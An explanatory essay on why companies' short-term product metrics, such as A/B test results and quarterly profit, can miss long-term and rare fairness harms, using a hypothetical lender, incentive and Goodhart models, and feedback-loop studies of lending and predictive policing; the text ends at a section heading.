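# Short-term product metrics and long-term fairness harms in companies that use machine learning

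## What product metrics measure and which fairness harms they miss

A product metric is a number a company uses to judge a product team's success, such as clicks, revenue, time spent or retention (the share of customers who stay). Companies that use machine learning, software that derives its rules from past data, rely heavily on these metrics because a model can change every few weeks and someone must decide whether each change is an improvement. Most of these metrics settle within days or a quarter, but some unfair effects of a model take years to appear, and others affect so few people that an ordinary test would probably not reveal them. The question of whether and why companies neglect such harms as a result involves computer science, economics and the study of organisations.

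A hypothetical company makes small personal loans online. A model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the company lends to those above a cutoff. Management judges the model team each quarter on profit and the volume of approved loans.

Real lenders report figures of this kind. Upstart (2026), an American company whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported 558,014 loans for the second quarter of 2026, up 50% from a year earlier, and a record contribution profit of $193 million (fee revenue less the cost of finding, verifying and servicing borrowers). About 19.7% of rate inquiries became loans, and 91% of loans went through with no human involvement on the company's side. None of the operating metrics that Upstart defines in the release distinguishes between groups of borrowers. Companies don't usually publish fairness tests in earnings releases, so this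 tells little about what Upstart checks internally, but it does show which numbers investors see every quarter.

### How a product team decides

Many technology companies put one product metric, which they call the North Star metric, above the others, and teams use it to set priorities and decide what to launch. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual routine at large companies. Engineers, data scientists and product managers build an idea and test it on a small share of traffic for one or two weeks. If the metrics look promising, they take the result to a launch review, which determines whether all users get the change. Teams can try more ideas when this process is faster.

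The trial in the middle of that routine is an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. At the lender, half the applicants in the test would get a decision from the old model and half from the new one. Because the assignment is random, the team can conclude that the model caused any difference too large to be due to chance.

In practice the North Star metric often moves too little for this to work. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), a paper from Netflix, reports that most product changes at a subscription service affect retention so slightly that only very large experiments can detect the effect. Teams therefore use a proxy metric, a quickly measured quantity that stands in for a slow or insensitive one. The lender also needs proxies, because it won't know the profit on a three-year loan for three years.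 Until then, the team relies on forecast profit and the first few payments. When Zito and colleagues compare short-term metrics with the long-term North Star, they take the long-term value from the last seven days of each experiment. That may be reasonable for a recommendation system, but it falls far short of the life of a loan.

Companies use guardrail metrics to protect themselves against some side effects. A guardrail metric is a number that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, even if the main metric improves. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rules that Spotify uses. In its example, the team wants to raise minutes of music played, the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, and the team also watches the share of users whose app crashes. The simplest form of the rule is to ship if at least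 one success metric shows a statistically significant improvement and the test can rule out an unacceptable drop in every guardrail. The lender might require that missed first payments rise by no more than half a percentage point. Statistically, a company could also make the gap between two groups of customers a guardrail, but somebody would have to choose the groups, the measure and the limit.

Companies also choose how strictly to enforce their guardrails. *AgentX* (2026), a report from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, describes AI agents that propose changes to the recommendation system, write the code, run the A/B tests and judge the results. In three weeks they turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes. Each business area has its own guardrails. Severe deterioration blocks a launch, while a moderate breach sends the change to human reviewers, who can still approve it if the gain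 is large enough. This automation makes the choice of metrics more important, because the agents treat the A/B result as the authoritative signal of success.

Companies also use these metrics in performance reviews. Drawing on 25 interviews, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that technology companies are likely to evaluate individuals on their contributions to North Star metrics rather than on ethics-related objectives. One interviewee said that, however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way."

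### Fairness outcomes, and two ways to measure them

A fairness outcome is how a system's benefits, errors and harms fall on different groups of people once the system is in use. The definition specifies use because people's reactions to a product can affect the outcome. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020), a paper from LinkedIn, points out that an algorithm may seem to treat men and women alike and still lead women to use the product less.

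For a lender, two measures are common. The first compares acceptance rates: does each group get loans at the same rate? Researchers call this demographic parity. The second looks only at applicants who would repay, and compares how many of them get a loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed this one under the name equal opportunity. In symbols, with Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a person who would repay, and G for the group, demographic parity requires

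$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = x) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = y),$$

while equal opportunity requires

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, G = x) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, G = y).$$

Suppose that for every 10,000 applicants the lender's old and new models would produce these (invented) results:

| | Old model, group X | Old model, group Y | New model, group X | New model, group Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
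| Would repay | 6,400 | 1,200 | 6,400 | 1,200 |
| Approved | 5,600 | 1,100 | 5,920 | 880 |
| Approved and would repay | 5,120 | 960 | 5,440 | 780 |
| Acceptance rate | 70% | 55% | 74% | 44% |
| Acceptance among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | 85% | 65% |

The old model meets equal opportunity exactly and fails demographic parity by 15 points. Whether that gap is unfair is open to dispute, because in this example 80% of group X and 60% of group Y would repay, so even a model that made no mistakes would fail demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues make this objection, and add that a lender could satisfy the measure by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates matched.

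The new model is worse for group Y on both measures, but it improves the team's metrics. Total approvals rise from 6,700 to 6,800, and defaults fall from 620 to 580. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default loses $1,500, profit rises from $894,000 to $996,000. Reviewers who looked only at profit and volume would approve the launch.

The table also includes a row of data that no lender has. A company learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a problem known as selective labels, so it can't directly count the refused applicants who would have repaid. A lender can easily compute acceptance rates from its own records, but it has to estimate equal opportunity, which is arguably the better measure.

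### Feedback loops and rare harms

The new model rejects 180 people in group Y who would have repaid and whom the old model would have approved. The immediate harm to each of them is a missed loan. The later effects depend on how the refusal changes the data.

In a feedback loop, a system's decisions change the data or people that its later decisions depend on. A refused applicant has no repaid loan to show. If other lenders also refuse, the person's credit record stays short, so the next model has less information and gives a lower score. The lender also now observes 880 group Y loans instead of 1,100, so it trains the next model on fewer examples from that group. Neither effect appears in the quarter of the launch, and the lower scores that follow may look like an accurate measure of risk.

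Credit data support part of this chain. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) describes two groups who struggle to get credit. "Credit invisibles" have no record, and "unscorable" consumers have records that are too short, too new or too stale to yield a score. The paper cites a 2016 finding by Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara that young, minority and low-income borrowers are over-represented among people without scores. This is consistent with a loop but doesn't establish one, since a young person may have no record simply because of age. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) classes a credit file as thin if it has fewer than nine lifetime accounts or less than ten years of history. It also points out that the earnings of minority and low-income workers are more exposed to recessions, so their defaults may be harder to predict whatever their files contain. To the extent that this causes the gap in accuracy,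 more lending would lengthen thin files without closing the gap.

A rare harm is a serious harm that occurs in such a small share of uses that averages and ordinary tests seldom reveal it. For example, the lender's new system might sometimes attribute a stranger's bankruptcy to an applicant, who is then refused a loan for the deposit on a flat and loses the flat. This error might have affected 1 applicant in 10,000 under the old system and 2 in 10,000 under the new one. If most of the victims share a few surnames that are common in one community, the error is a fairness outcome as well as a defect.

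The standard sample-size formula, which Chou reproduces, shows how hard this is to see. To detect an effect of size τ with 80% probability, each version in the test needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(z + 0.84)^2\,\omega}{\tau^2}$$

people, where ω is the variance of the outcome from person to person and z is the threshold for statistical significance (1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level). Detecting a rise in approvals from 67% to 68% takes around 27,000 applicants per version. Detecting the doubling of the bankruptcy error takes around 185,000. In a test with 50,000 applicants per version, the team should expect about five errors under the old model and ten under the new one. If each error costs the lender $1,000 in complaints, the extra five cost $5,000, against a gain in profit of about $510,000.

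### Why a harm can be missing from a metric

Timing is the most familiar reason that product metrics miss fairness harms. The A/B test ends after two weeks and the quarter after thirteen, but the refused applicant's thin credit file starts to matter the next year. Metrics leave out any harm that happens after the measurement window, however large or widespread.

Metrics can also miss harm to people they don't count. Refused applicants generate neither profit nor defaults, so they don't appear in the profit figure. In other cases the people are in the data, but only as part of a total. Saint-Jacques and colleagues give the example of a website with ten users who each visit once a day. A change that doubles total visits might double everyone's, or it might more than quadruple some users' visits and reduce the rest, and the average would be the same either way. They found that LinkedIn changes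 that were meant to be neutral and had no detectable effect on the average often still affected some users. Part of the difficulty is knowing which groups to compare. In *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, also from LinkedIn, Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022) distinguish between checking groups chosen in advance and searching the data for groups that nobody had thought to check.

The last reason is that some harms are rare. The bankruptcy error happens inside the window and to people the lender counts, but there are too few cases to distinguish from chance.

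These problems are worth separating because a fix for one may do nothing for another. Waiting three years to measure true profit would still leave out everyone the lender refused. Ten bankruptcy errors are too few for a statistically clear result, and breaking them down by group would leave even fewer in each group. The fall in group Y's acceptance rate from 55% to 44% is easier to detect. By the same formula, about 250 group Y applicants per version would be enough, so if the lender misses the fall, it is because nobody checked. Many real cases will involve more than one of these problems. For example, the 180 refused applicants are uncounted today, and the damage to their credit records comes later.

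### Whether metrics and fairness conflict

A short-term metric does not have to work against fairness. The lender missed out on $54,000 in profit by turning away 180 creditworthy people who would each have brought in $300. A model that predicted group Y's repayment more accurately could both raise profit and narrow the gap.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues describe a LinkedIn feature that alerts job seekers within minutes of a suitable posting. It raised engagement, especially among members with weak professional networks, and reduced inequality in engagement. (The company disguised the sizes of the effects, so only their direction is informative.) They also describe a promotion that did no harm on average but increased inequality, and which the company eventually cancelled. Employees selected these examples, which concern inequality of engagement rather than of loans or jobs. Still, they show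 that improving a product metric doesn't always conflict with reducing inequality.

When profit and fairness conflict, the size of the conflict depends on the definition of fairness. In a case study of American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 69.8% under demographic parity. Both figures cover a single round of lending and leave out any later change in who can repay.

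Companies already test whether short-term metrics predict long-term success. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) compares short-term movements in a proxy with long-term movements in the North Star metric across 554 A/B tests, to see how often they move in the same direction. Across more than 300 experiments, Zito and colleagues found that the metrics which respond most readily in the short term tend to correlate least with the long-term North Star. But even a proxy that tracked the North Star perfectly could miss fairness harms, since both measure the company's success. A direct test would make the same comparison with fairness outcomes in place of the North Star. Saint-Jacques and colleagues came fairly close, with thousands of experiments, but they report lessons and examples rather than how often engagement and equality moved in opposite directions.

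Without such a tally, the case has to rest on several kinds of evidence, each useful for something different. Theories of organisations and incentives can explain why a firm would favour what it can measure, but that explanation may not be the right one for a given company. Formal models, such as the one in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) of how lending changes the credit scores of different groups, show what follows if their assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can establish cause, but only for the people in them and for as long as they run. Audits, court records and company reports document harm in systems that people actually use, but they are a poor guide to how common such harm is because they tend to exist where somebody already suspected a problem. Interviews with people who work on responsible AI, including the 26 in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova,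 Yang and colleagues, 2021), show how employees experience the pressure of targets, but not how many customers that pressure harms.

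## Theories of why measured results crowd out unmeasured ones

The simplest explanation for neglected fairness work is that people do what their employer pays them to do. The standard economic model of this comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which tries to explain why so many employers pay a flat wage even when they could measure and reward output. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, an engineer whose bonus depends on a product metric may work on that metric and neglect fairness.

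### A worker with two tasks

An engineer at the hypothetical lender splits her effort between product work, e₁, which moves the team's metric, and fairness work, e₂, such as finding out which creditworthy people the model turns away. The company pays a bonus b for each unit of product work. It pays nothing for fairness work because it has no way to measure it. She does care about fairness, though, and each unit of that work is worth 0.4 to her. She chooses the two efforts to make

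$$b\,e_1 + 0.4\,e_2 - \left[\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1^2 + e_2^2) + 0.5\,e_1 e_2\right]$$

as large as possible. The bracket is the cost of her effort. Its last term makes the tasks compete, since the more she does of one, the more each unit of the other costs her.

At the best mix, a little more of either task brings her exactly what it costs, so b = e₁ + 0.5e₂ and 0.4 = e₂ + 0.5e₁. For bonuses between 0.2 and 0.8, this gives

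$$e_1 = \frac{b - 0.2}{0.75}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{0.4 - 0.5\,b}{0.75}.$$

| Bonus per unit of product work | Product effort | Fairness effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

Her concern for fairness is the same in every row, but raising the bonus from 0.4 to 0.7 cuts her fairness effort by three quarters, because product work takes up effort she would otherwise spend on fairness.

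Whether a sensible company would set the bonus that high depends on how much fairness work is worth to it. Suppose a unit of product work is worth 1 to the company, a unit of fairness work is worth v, and the company measures product work exactly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then gives a best bonus of 1 − 0.5v, so at v = 1.2 the company should pay only 0.4. But the formula applies only if the company wants some of both kinds of work. In this example, if v is below about 0.75, the company does better to pay a bonus of 1 and give up on fairness work. (This counts the engineer's satisfaction as well as the profit, because the company can adjust her base salary.) A company that values fairness work half as much as product work therefore gets none of it.

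Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that pay rises in a straight line with measured output and that the worker divides her effort as she likes. They consider the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in jobs with piece rates or commissions. Few engineers earn a commission, so applying the model to them means counting ratings and promotions as pay, which fits the model less well.

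The most important assumption is that the tasks compete. If the cross term were −0.5 instead of 0.5, each task would make the other easier, and raising the bonus from 0.4 to 0.7 would increase fairness effort from 0.8 to 1.0. Cleaning up the records of applicants with thin credit files might be an example. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that the relevant cost is the worker's own cost of effort. Two tasks can be very good for the business in combination and still compete for the worker's time.

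Some evidence supports the general idea. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents on commission, when they found individual sales hard to measure. This fits the model, but it is weak evidence about how engineers treat fairness.

The obvious remedy is a weaker bonus, but this also reduces product work. In the table, lowering the bonus from 0.7 back to 0.4 restores most of the fairness effort and loses 60% of the product effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a flat wage can be best when the unmeasured task is essential. This assumes people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. An employer can also restrict the competing activity, as offices do when they ban personal phone calls. The lender might set aside weeks in which nobody may launch anything.

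Another remedy is to separate the jobs, giving strong bonuses to people whose work is easy to measure and weak ones to the rest. Suppose the company has two such engineers. If one does only product work for a bonus of 0.8 and the other only fairness work for a flat salary, together they produce 0.8 units of product work and 0.4 of fairness work, at a total effort cost of 0.40. Two engineers in mixed jobs with a bonus of 0.5 would produce the same amounts at a total effort cost of 0.28. Separation is more attractive when the tasks are perfect substitutes, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume in that part of the paper, because any bonus above 0.4 would then eliminate fairness work in a mixed job. They also warn that some tasks, such as producing output and maintaining its quality, can't always be separated. This seems true of fairness in lending, because a separate fairness engineer can find a problem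 in the model, but the product engineer usually has to fix it.

### Rewarding the wrong thing, and Goodhart's law

In the multitask model, the company understands what its bonus does and accepts the result, but managers may also misjudge what a bonus will do. Kerr's 1975 essay on the "folly of rewarding A while hoping for B" urged organisations to align their rewards with the behaviour they want. A later reply, *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), objects that accounting researchers had since reduced this advice to incentive pay, as if measuring and rewarding the right thing were enough to obtain it. If the lender's managers have made the mistake Kerr describes, pointing it out might be enough, but if they have already weighed fairness and set v at 0.3, they will keep the bonus.

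In its original form, Goodhart's law holds that a pattern observed in data usually breaks down once somebody uses it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). This problem doesn't depend on how workers divide their effort. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that people now use the name for several distinct failures.

Selection alone can produce a gap between a model's forecast and its true value. Suppose a lender builds many candidate models and launches the one with the highest forecast profit. Each forecast is the model's true value plus a gap. If value and gap are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, a model that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The forecast is too high, but choosing the highest score is still the right policy. If the gap instead has a heavy tail, extreme values are much more common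 than under a bell curve. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a large gap than from a good model, and the model's expected true value falls back towards the average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a metric depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the metric and the true goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent. They find that this doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, but they give an example of over-optimisation when the gap has a heavy tail.

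These results apply to rare harms, which are absent from the metric and occasionally enormous, only if whatever causes the harm also raises profit. Otherwise, choosing models by profit doesn't select harmful ones. A cheap record-matching service that confuses people with similar surnames would meet this condition, but a bug unrelated to profit wouldn't. The results also concern extreme optimisation, so they apply more to a company whose automated agents test hundreds of changes a month than to a team that tests three.

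### Sacrificing later value

Some neglected harms eventually cost the company money through lost customers or lawsuits, but pressure from shareholders may not prevent them. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows how managers can sacrifice later profit even when investors are perfectly rational.

In his model, managers can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's on bad terms, for example by cutting back on looking after clients. Investors see earnings but not the borrowing. Because high earnings today usually mean high earnings later, an extra dollar now raises the share price. Managers care about that price because they expect to sell some of their shares, or fear a takeover. They keep borrowing until the next dollar of current earnings costs

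$$\frac{1 + r}{1 - \pi}\left(1 + \frac{\pi a}{r}\right)$$

dollars next year, where r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of their shares they expect to sell, and a is how far an extra dollar today raises investors' forecast for each later year. Take r = 10%, π = 5% and a = 0.2. The managers will give up as much as $1.27 next year to report $1 more now, whereas managers who ignored the share price would stop at $1.10.

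Investors know this and discount the earnings accordingly, so they aren't fooled. But they couldn't see that a manager had stopped borrowing, so they would discount her earnings anyway. No manager therefore has reason to stop first, even though everyone would be better off without the borrowing.

Stein's model depends on the assumption that outsiders can't see when managers sacrifice future profit. Investors can see a new factory, so managers have little reason to skimp on it. But if a lender follows up refused applicants for three years, the cost is included in operating expenses, and investors see only a lower margin. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat the choice between growth and profit margins as a multitask problem for the whole firm, with investors shifting their emphasis between the two. Upstart's quarterly release reports both loan volume and contribution profit, so it serves investors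 who emphasize either one. Because Stein's managers sacrifice only their own firm's future profit, his model can explain why a lender ignores a lawsuit five years away, but not why it ignores a harm that will never cost it anything.

### Why prevention earns no credit

Managers can fall into the same pattern without pressure from the stock market. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they work. Its title quotes an engineer at a car company.

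Repenning and Sterman divide working time into producing output and improving the process that produces it. Improvement builds what they call capability, which slowly decays without maintenance. A team that misses its target can skip maintenance and spend the hours on output. Capability doesn't fall straight away, so output rises for a while and the shortcut appears to have worked. Later, capability declines, and the team misses its target again and cuts more maintenance. They call this cycle the capability trap.

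Managers don't easily learn from experience that pressure for more output crowds out improvement work. Suppose they demand six more hours of output per person each week, and employees find two by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping improvement work. Managers see only the total, so they overestimate the benefit of the pressure by a factor of three. When capability drops months later, they tend to blame laziness and increase the pressure. The company also promotes people who rescue failing projects, and those people then favour others like themselves.

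Fairness work at the lender would often be this kind of prevention. An engineer who spends a month improving the matching of bankruptcy records might spare five applicants from the error, but the dashboard would look the same as if she had done nothing. Repenning and Sterman add that such work is risky as well as slow, because teams often fail to find the root cause. A manager could therefore have sensible reasons to refuse it.

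The analogy with factories may also be too hopeful. People who neglect machines eventually see them break down, but a lender that refuses an applicant may never learn anything that would make it reconsider, because the applicant goes elsewhere.

### Harms that cost the company little

The mechanisms so far could operate even in a company that would gain from doing better, but often the company wouldn't gain. The lender gives up $54,000 in profit on the 180 creditworthy people it rejects. If each of them then pays $1,000 more for a loan elsewhere (an invented figure), together they lose another $180,000. Even if the lender forecast its own long-term profit perfectly, it would count only the $54,000, which is less than a quarter of the total loss. Economists call the part that falls on outsiders an externality. In the multitask example, this externality is a reason for v to be low, because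 v is the value of fairness work to the company, not to the applicants.

Courts can make the company bear some of this cost, but only up to what it can pay. Shavell (1986) observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000. For example, a start-up with $2 million in assets might sell software that has a 5% chance of causing $10 million of losses. A $90,000 safety check that reduced the chance to 1% would prevent $400,000 of expected losses, so it would be worth doing. But even if the company must pay for any harm it causes (strict liability), the check saves it only 4% of $2 million, or $80,000, so it will skip the check.

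Shavell shows that this problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company that took proper care owes nothing. The check would then remove the whole 5% risk of losing $2 million. That is worth $100,000 to the company, so the company would pay for the check. This works only if a court can tell what proper care was. Insurance can help too, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can't observe how careful a company is. The limit on assets will rarely matter for the largest technology companies and is more relevant to start-ups and thinly funded subsidiaries.

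### Sincere policies with little effect

Many companies have published fairness principles and hired people to apply them. Sociological research on decoupling may explain how they could still neglect fairness. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation announces a policy and doesn't follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the policy, but the policy does little for its intended purpose. The paper argues that researchers have concentrated on policy–practice decoupling, although means–ends decoupling is more common and has greater consequences.

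The theory of means–ends decoupling holds that organisations carry out their policies because outsiders now demand transparency, and an organisation caught ignoring its own policy looks dishonest. Whether the policy works is much harder for anyone to check. As Ali and colleagues summarise the theory, this decoupling is most likely where outcomes are hard to measure, people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and outside demands are fragmented. They consider AI ethics a good candidate.

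The lender could require a fairness review before every launch. Even if employees filled in the template honestly, compared acceptance rates and discussed the gap, they couldn't count the refused applicants who would have repaid, and nobody would still be watching when a thin credit file led to a second refusal a year later. Bromley and Powell expect more complex structures, constant reform and resources diverted from the original goal, which fits a company that responds to criticism with more forms and another committee. Stricter enforcement might make things worse by leaving reviewers less time to pursue anything the template doesn't mention.

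Sincerity is therefore a poor guide to results. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a review of the research, likewise notes that an organisation can carry out a research and development policy in good faith and still miss its goals. Sincerity also varies. In 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, found that firms under identical pressure departed from their policies for different reasons. Where firms left the response to local units, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. An outsider who sees only the gap can't tell whether it was deliberate.

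Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, conclude from earlier research that closing the gap between policy and practice usually takes either outside pressure or commitment from senior management. Either would make the lender carry out its review, but the review would be effective only if someone also tracked what happened to applicants.

### Neglect as a correctable mistake

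A more optimistic theory is that a far-sighted company will protect its reputation, so neglecting fairness is a mistake that better information can correct. Unfair treatment can drive away customers and staff and attract lawsuits, and a lender that rejects good borrowers loses them to competitors. Impatient shareholders need not stop a company from taking this long view. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* sets out the argument that if the share price rises as soon as a company makes a worthwhile long-term investment, even a shareholder who sells next week gains.

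The economist Michael Jensen, whose view Stein disputes, blamed short-sightedness on managers who own little stock and earn bonuses for accounting profits, or who misunderstand what moves share prices. A company could fix either problem. Jensen also pointed to a finding by McConnell and Muscarella that, outside the oil industry, share prices rose when companies announced more investment. Stein replies that his own model predicts this, because if managers reject all but the very best projects, investors especially welcome news that one has been approved. He concedes that short-sightedness is hard to test, because managers are most likely to sacrifice investments that don't appear in the accounts.

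The reputation account would be hard to defend if companies with credible internal evidence of a harm and an affordable fix regularly did nothing, particularly if their owners could wait for the return. A subtler problem would arise if companies repaired harms a journalist could find but left equally serious ones that no outsider could detect. Concern for reputation would then lead to repairs, but it would protect only some of the people harmed.

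### Neglect as a result of profit and power

Critics of corporate ethics programmes argue that the people who gain from a product choose its metrics, while those it harms have no say. Ali and colleagues describe a literature that treats these programmes as "ethics washing", or as a way to tame ethical debate and subordinate it to corporate interests. With a better metric, the lender would know exactly how much it earns by rejecting group Y, and it might then reject that group more efficiently. If outsiders forced it to adopt a fairness metric, it could pick a definition that its current model already satisfies. On this view, the multitask model leaves out the real dispute, which is over who sets v, because it takes v as given.

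Cheap improvements don't count against this account, since a profit-seeking company would make them anyway. LinkedIn's decision to cancel a promotion that increased inequality counts slightly against it, but it is unclear how much money LinkedIn gave up. Stronger evidence would be a company that adopted a fairness metric without a legal or public threat, then repeatedly gave up substantial profit because of what the metric showed. The evidence would be stronger still if harm fell across many companies after they merely began to measure it, with the same people in charge.

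### Neglect as a reasonable response to uncertainty

Product managers might object that delay also harms people. In the lender's table, the new model approves 140 more creditworthy people per 10,000 applicants than the old one, even after accounting for the losses in group Y. During each month of further study, such applicants are denied loans. The harm from a thin credit file is less certain because it depends on a series of events, any of which may not happen, and the lender can withdraw the model if evidence of harm appears. Critics can imagine far more harms than will occur, and a company that investigated all of them would launch nothing. Prevention work also often fails, so some of the delay would protect no one.

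This is a serious argument for launching under uncertainty but a much weaker one for not checking for harm, since the lender could measure group Y's acceptance rate during the A/B test without delaying the launch. Being able to withdraw a model is also of little use if nobody collects the evidence that would prompt a withdrawal, or if the damage to someone's credit record outlasts the model.

The uncertainty account would fail as an explanation of how companies behave if they were just as slow to act on confirmed harms as on uncertain ones, or if they routinely skipped checks that took almost no money or effort. It would be much weaker as a justification if records showed that most warnings made before launch had proved correct and that heeding them would have taken only a few weeks.

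## Mathematical models and simulations of feedback loops

Granting or refusing someone a loan may harm them only after several further events. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to examine whether fairness rules for lenders leave the group they are meant to protect better off after one round of loans.

### When a loan helps and when it harms

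Suppose that a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change in score is

$$75\,p - 150\,(1-p) = 225\,p - 150,$$

which is positive only if p is above 2/3. Suppose also that the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Its expected profit is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, so it lends only to people with p above 0.8. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying is a bad risk for this bank, but a loan would raise her score by 19 points on average. An applicant with a 50% chance would lose 37.5 points on average.

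A fairness rule that makes the bank lend more will therefore help people between the two thresholds and harm people below the lower one. The effect on the whole group depends on how far down the bank goes. Take a group of 100 people, of whom 20 have an 85% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 50% chance:

| Share of the group that gets loans | Bank's profit from the group | Average change in score |
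|---|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | 5 | +8 |
| 50% (best for the group) | −2.5 | +14 |
| 70% | −32.5 | +6 |
| 90% | −62.5 | −1 |

Liu and colleagues call the relationship between the first and last columns the outcome curve. At 70%, the group's average score still rises, but less than it would if the bank cared only about profit. At 90%, the average score falls.

Demographic parity (equal acceptance rates) is most likely to cause over-lending when the disadvantaged group is small. If the most profitable acceptance rate for the other group is 90% and the disadvantaged group is a small minority, the bank will lend to about 90% of both groups, because losses on so few people barely reduce its profit. If the disadvantaged group is larger, the bank will choose a lower common rate, which may well help that group.

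Equal opportunity, which equalizes approval rates only among creditworthy applicants, often leads to more cautious lending than demographic parity. But Liu and colleagues find settings where equal opportunity harms the disadvantaged group and demographic parity helps it, as well as settings where the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can even make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit. This happens if the profit-maximizing policy approves creditworthy people in that group at a higher rate than creditworthy people in the other group, despite the disadvantaged group's lower overall approval rate.

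In this model, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, but only because the model assumes the bank requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need to keep their scores from falling on average. A lender whose fees let it break even at a 50% chance of repayment would lend to people whose scores would then fall on average.

The model also assumes that refusal does no harm on average, so it leaves out the damage from a thin credit file. Including that damage would strengthen the case for lending more. The case is also stronger when a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because it starts out lending too little. Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules then help in a wider range of cases. They also suggest maximising the group's average score subject to a limit on lost profit, which is a more direct approach. In the table, a bank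 willing to give up 7.5 units of profit would stop at 50%. To use this approach, a bank would have to know how loans change people's scores.

### Patrols that find crime where they look

In Liu and colleagues' model, decisions change people, but decisions can also change only the record of what people do. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study software that sends police to districts according to past recorded crime and then learns from the crimes those police discover.

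An urn can model software that uses past crime data to assign police patrols. The urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, which represent past crimes in two districts. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and an officer patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate. The red district initially gets 60% of the patrols, so on average it supplies 60% of the new balls, and its expected share stays at 60%. In any single run, the share drifts and then settles at a random value, usually between 50% and 70%. More data therefore doesn't help the software learn that the crime rates are the same.

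If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that with rates of 10% and 11%, the second district eventually receives all the patrols, although its proportionate share would be 52%. However, if the second district starts with 40 of 100 balls, it would typically need more than a trillion recorded crimes to reach 90% of patrols.

Patrols concentrate in one district much faster if the gap between districts is wider and the software discards old records, because recent patrols then supply most of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, deleting each record with a 1% probability per round. Within 1,000 simulated days, almost all patrols went to the busier of two districts, although its proportionate share was 56.7%. Including crime reports from residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

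Their correction discards a larger share of the crimes discovered in places that police visit more. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate and one gets 90% of patrols. Over 1,000 days, with a 10% chance of finding a crime each day, officers record 90 crimes there and 10 in the other district. Dropping 90% of the records from the first district and 10% from the second leaves 9 from each. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing product, this correction brought the predictions close to the correct rates without changing the software. It assumes that the crimes officers discover track the true crime rate. If they record minor offences more diligently in one district, the correction may not work.

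The mistake is to treat the number of crimes police discover as a measure of crime without adjusting for the number of patrols. A product team makes the same mistake if it ranks items by clicks and ignores how often users saw each one. Lenders are less exposed to this loop because a credit model usually estimates the share of loans that are repaid. Making fewer loans to a group makes the estimates for that group noisier but doesn't automatically lower them.

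### Outcomes the lender never sees

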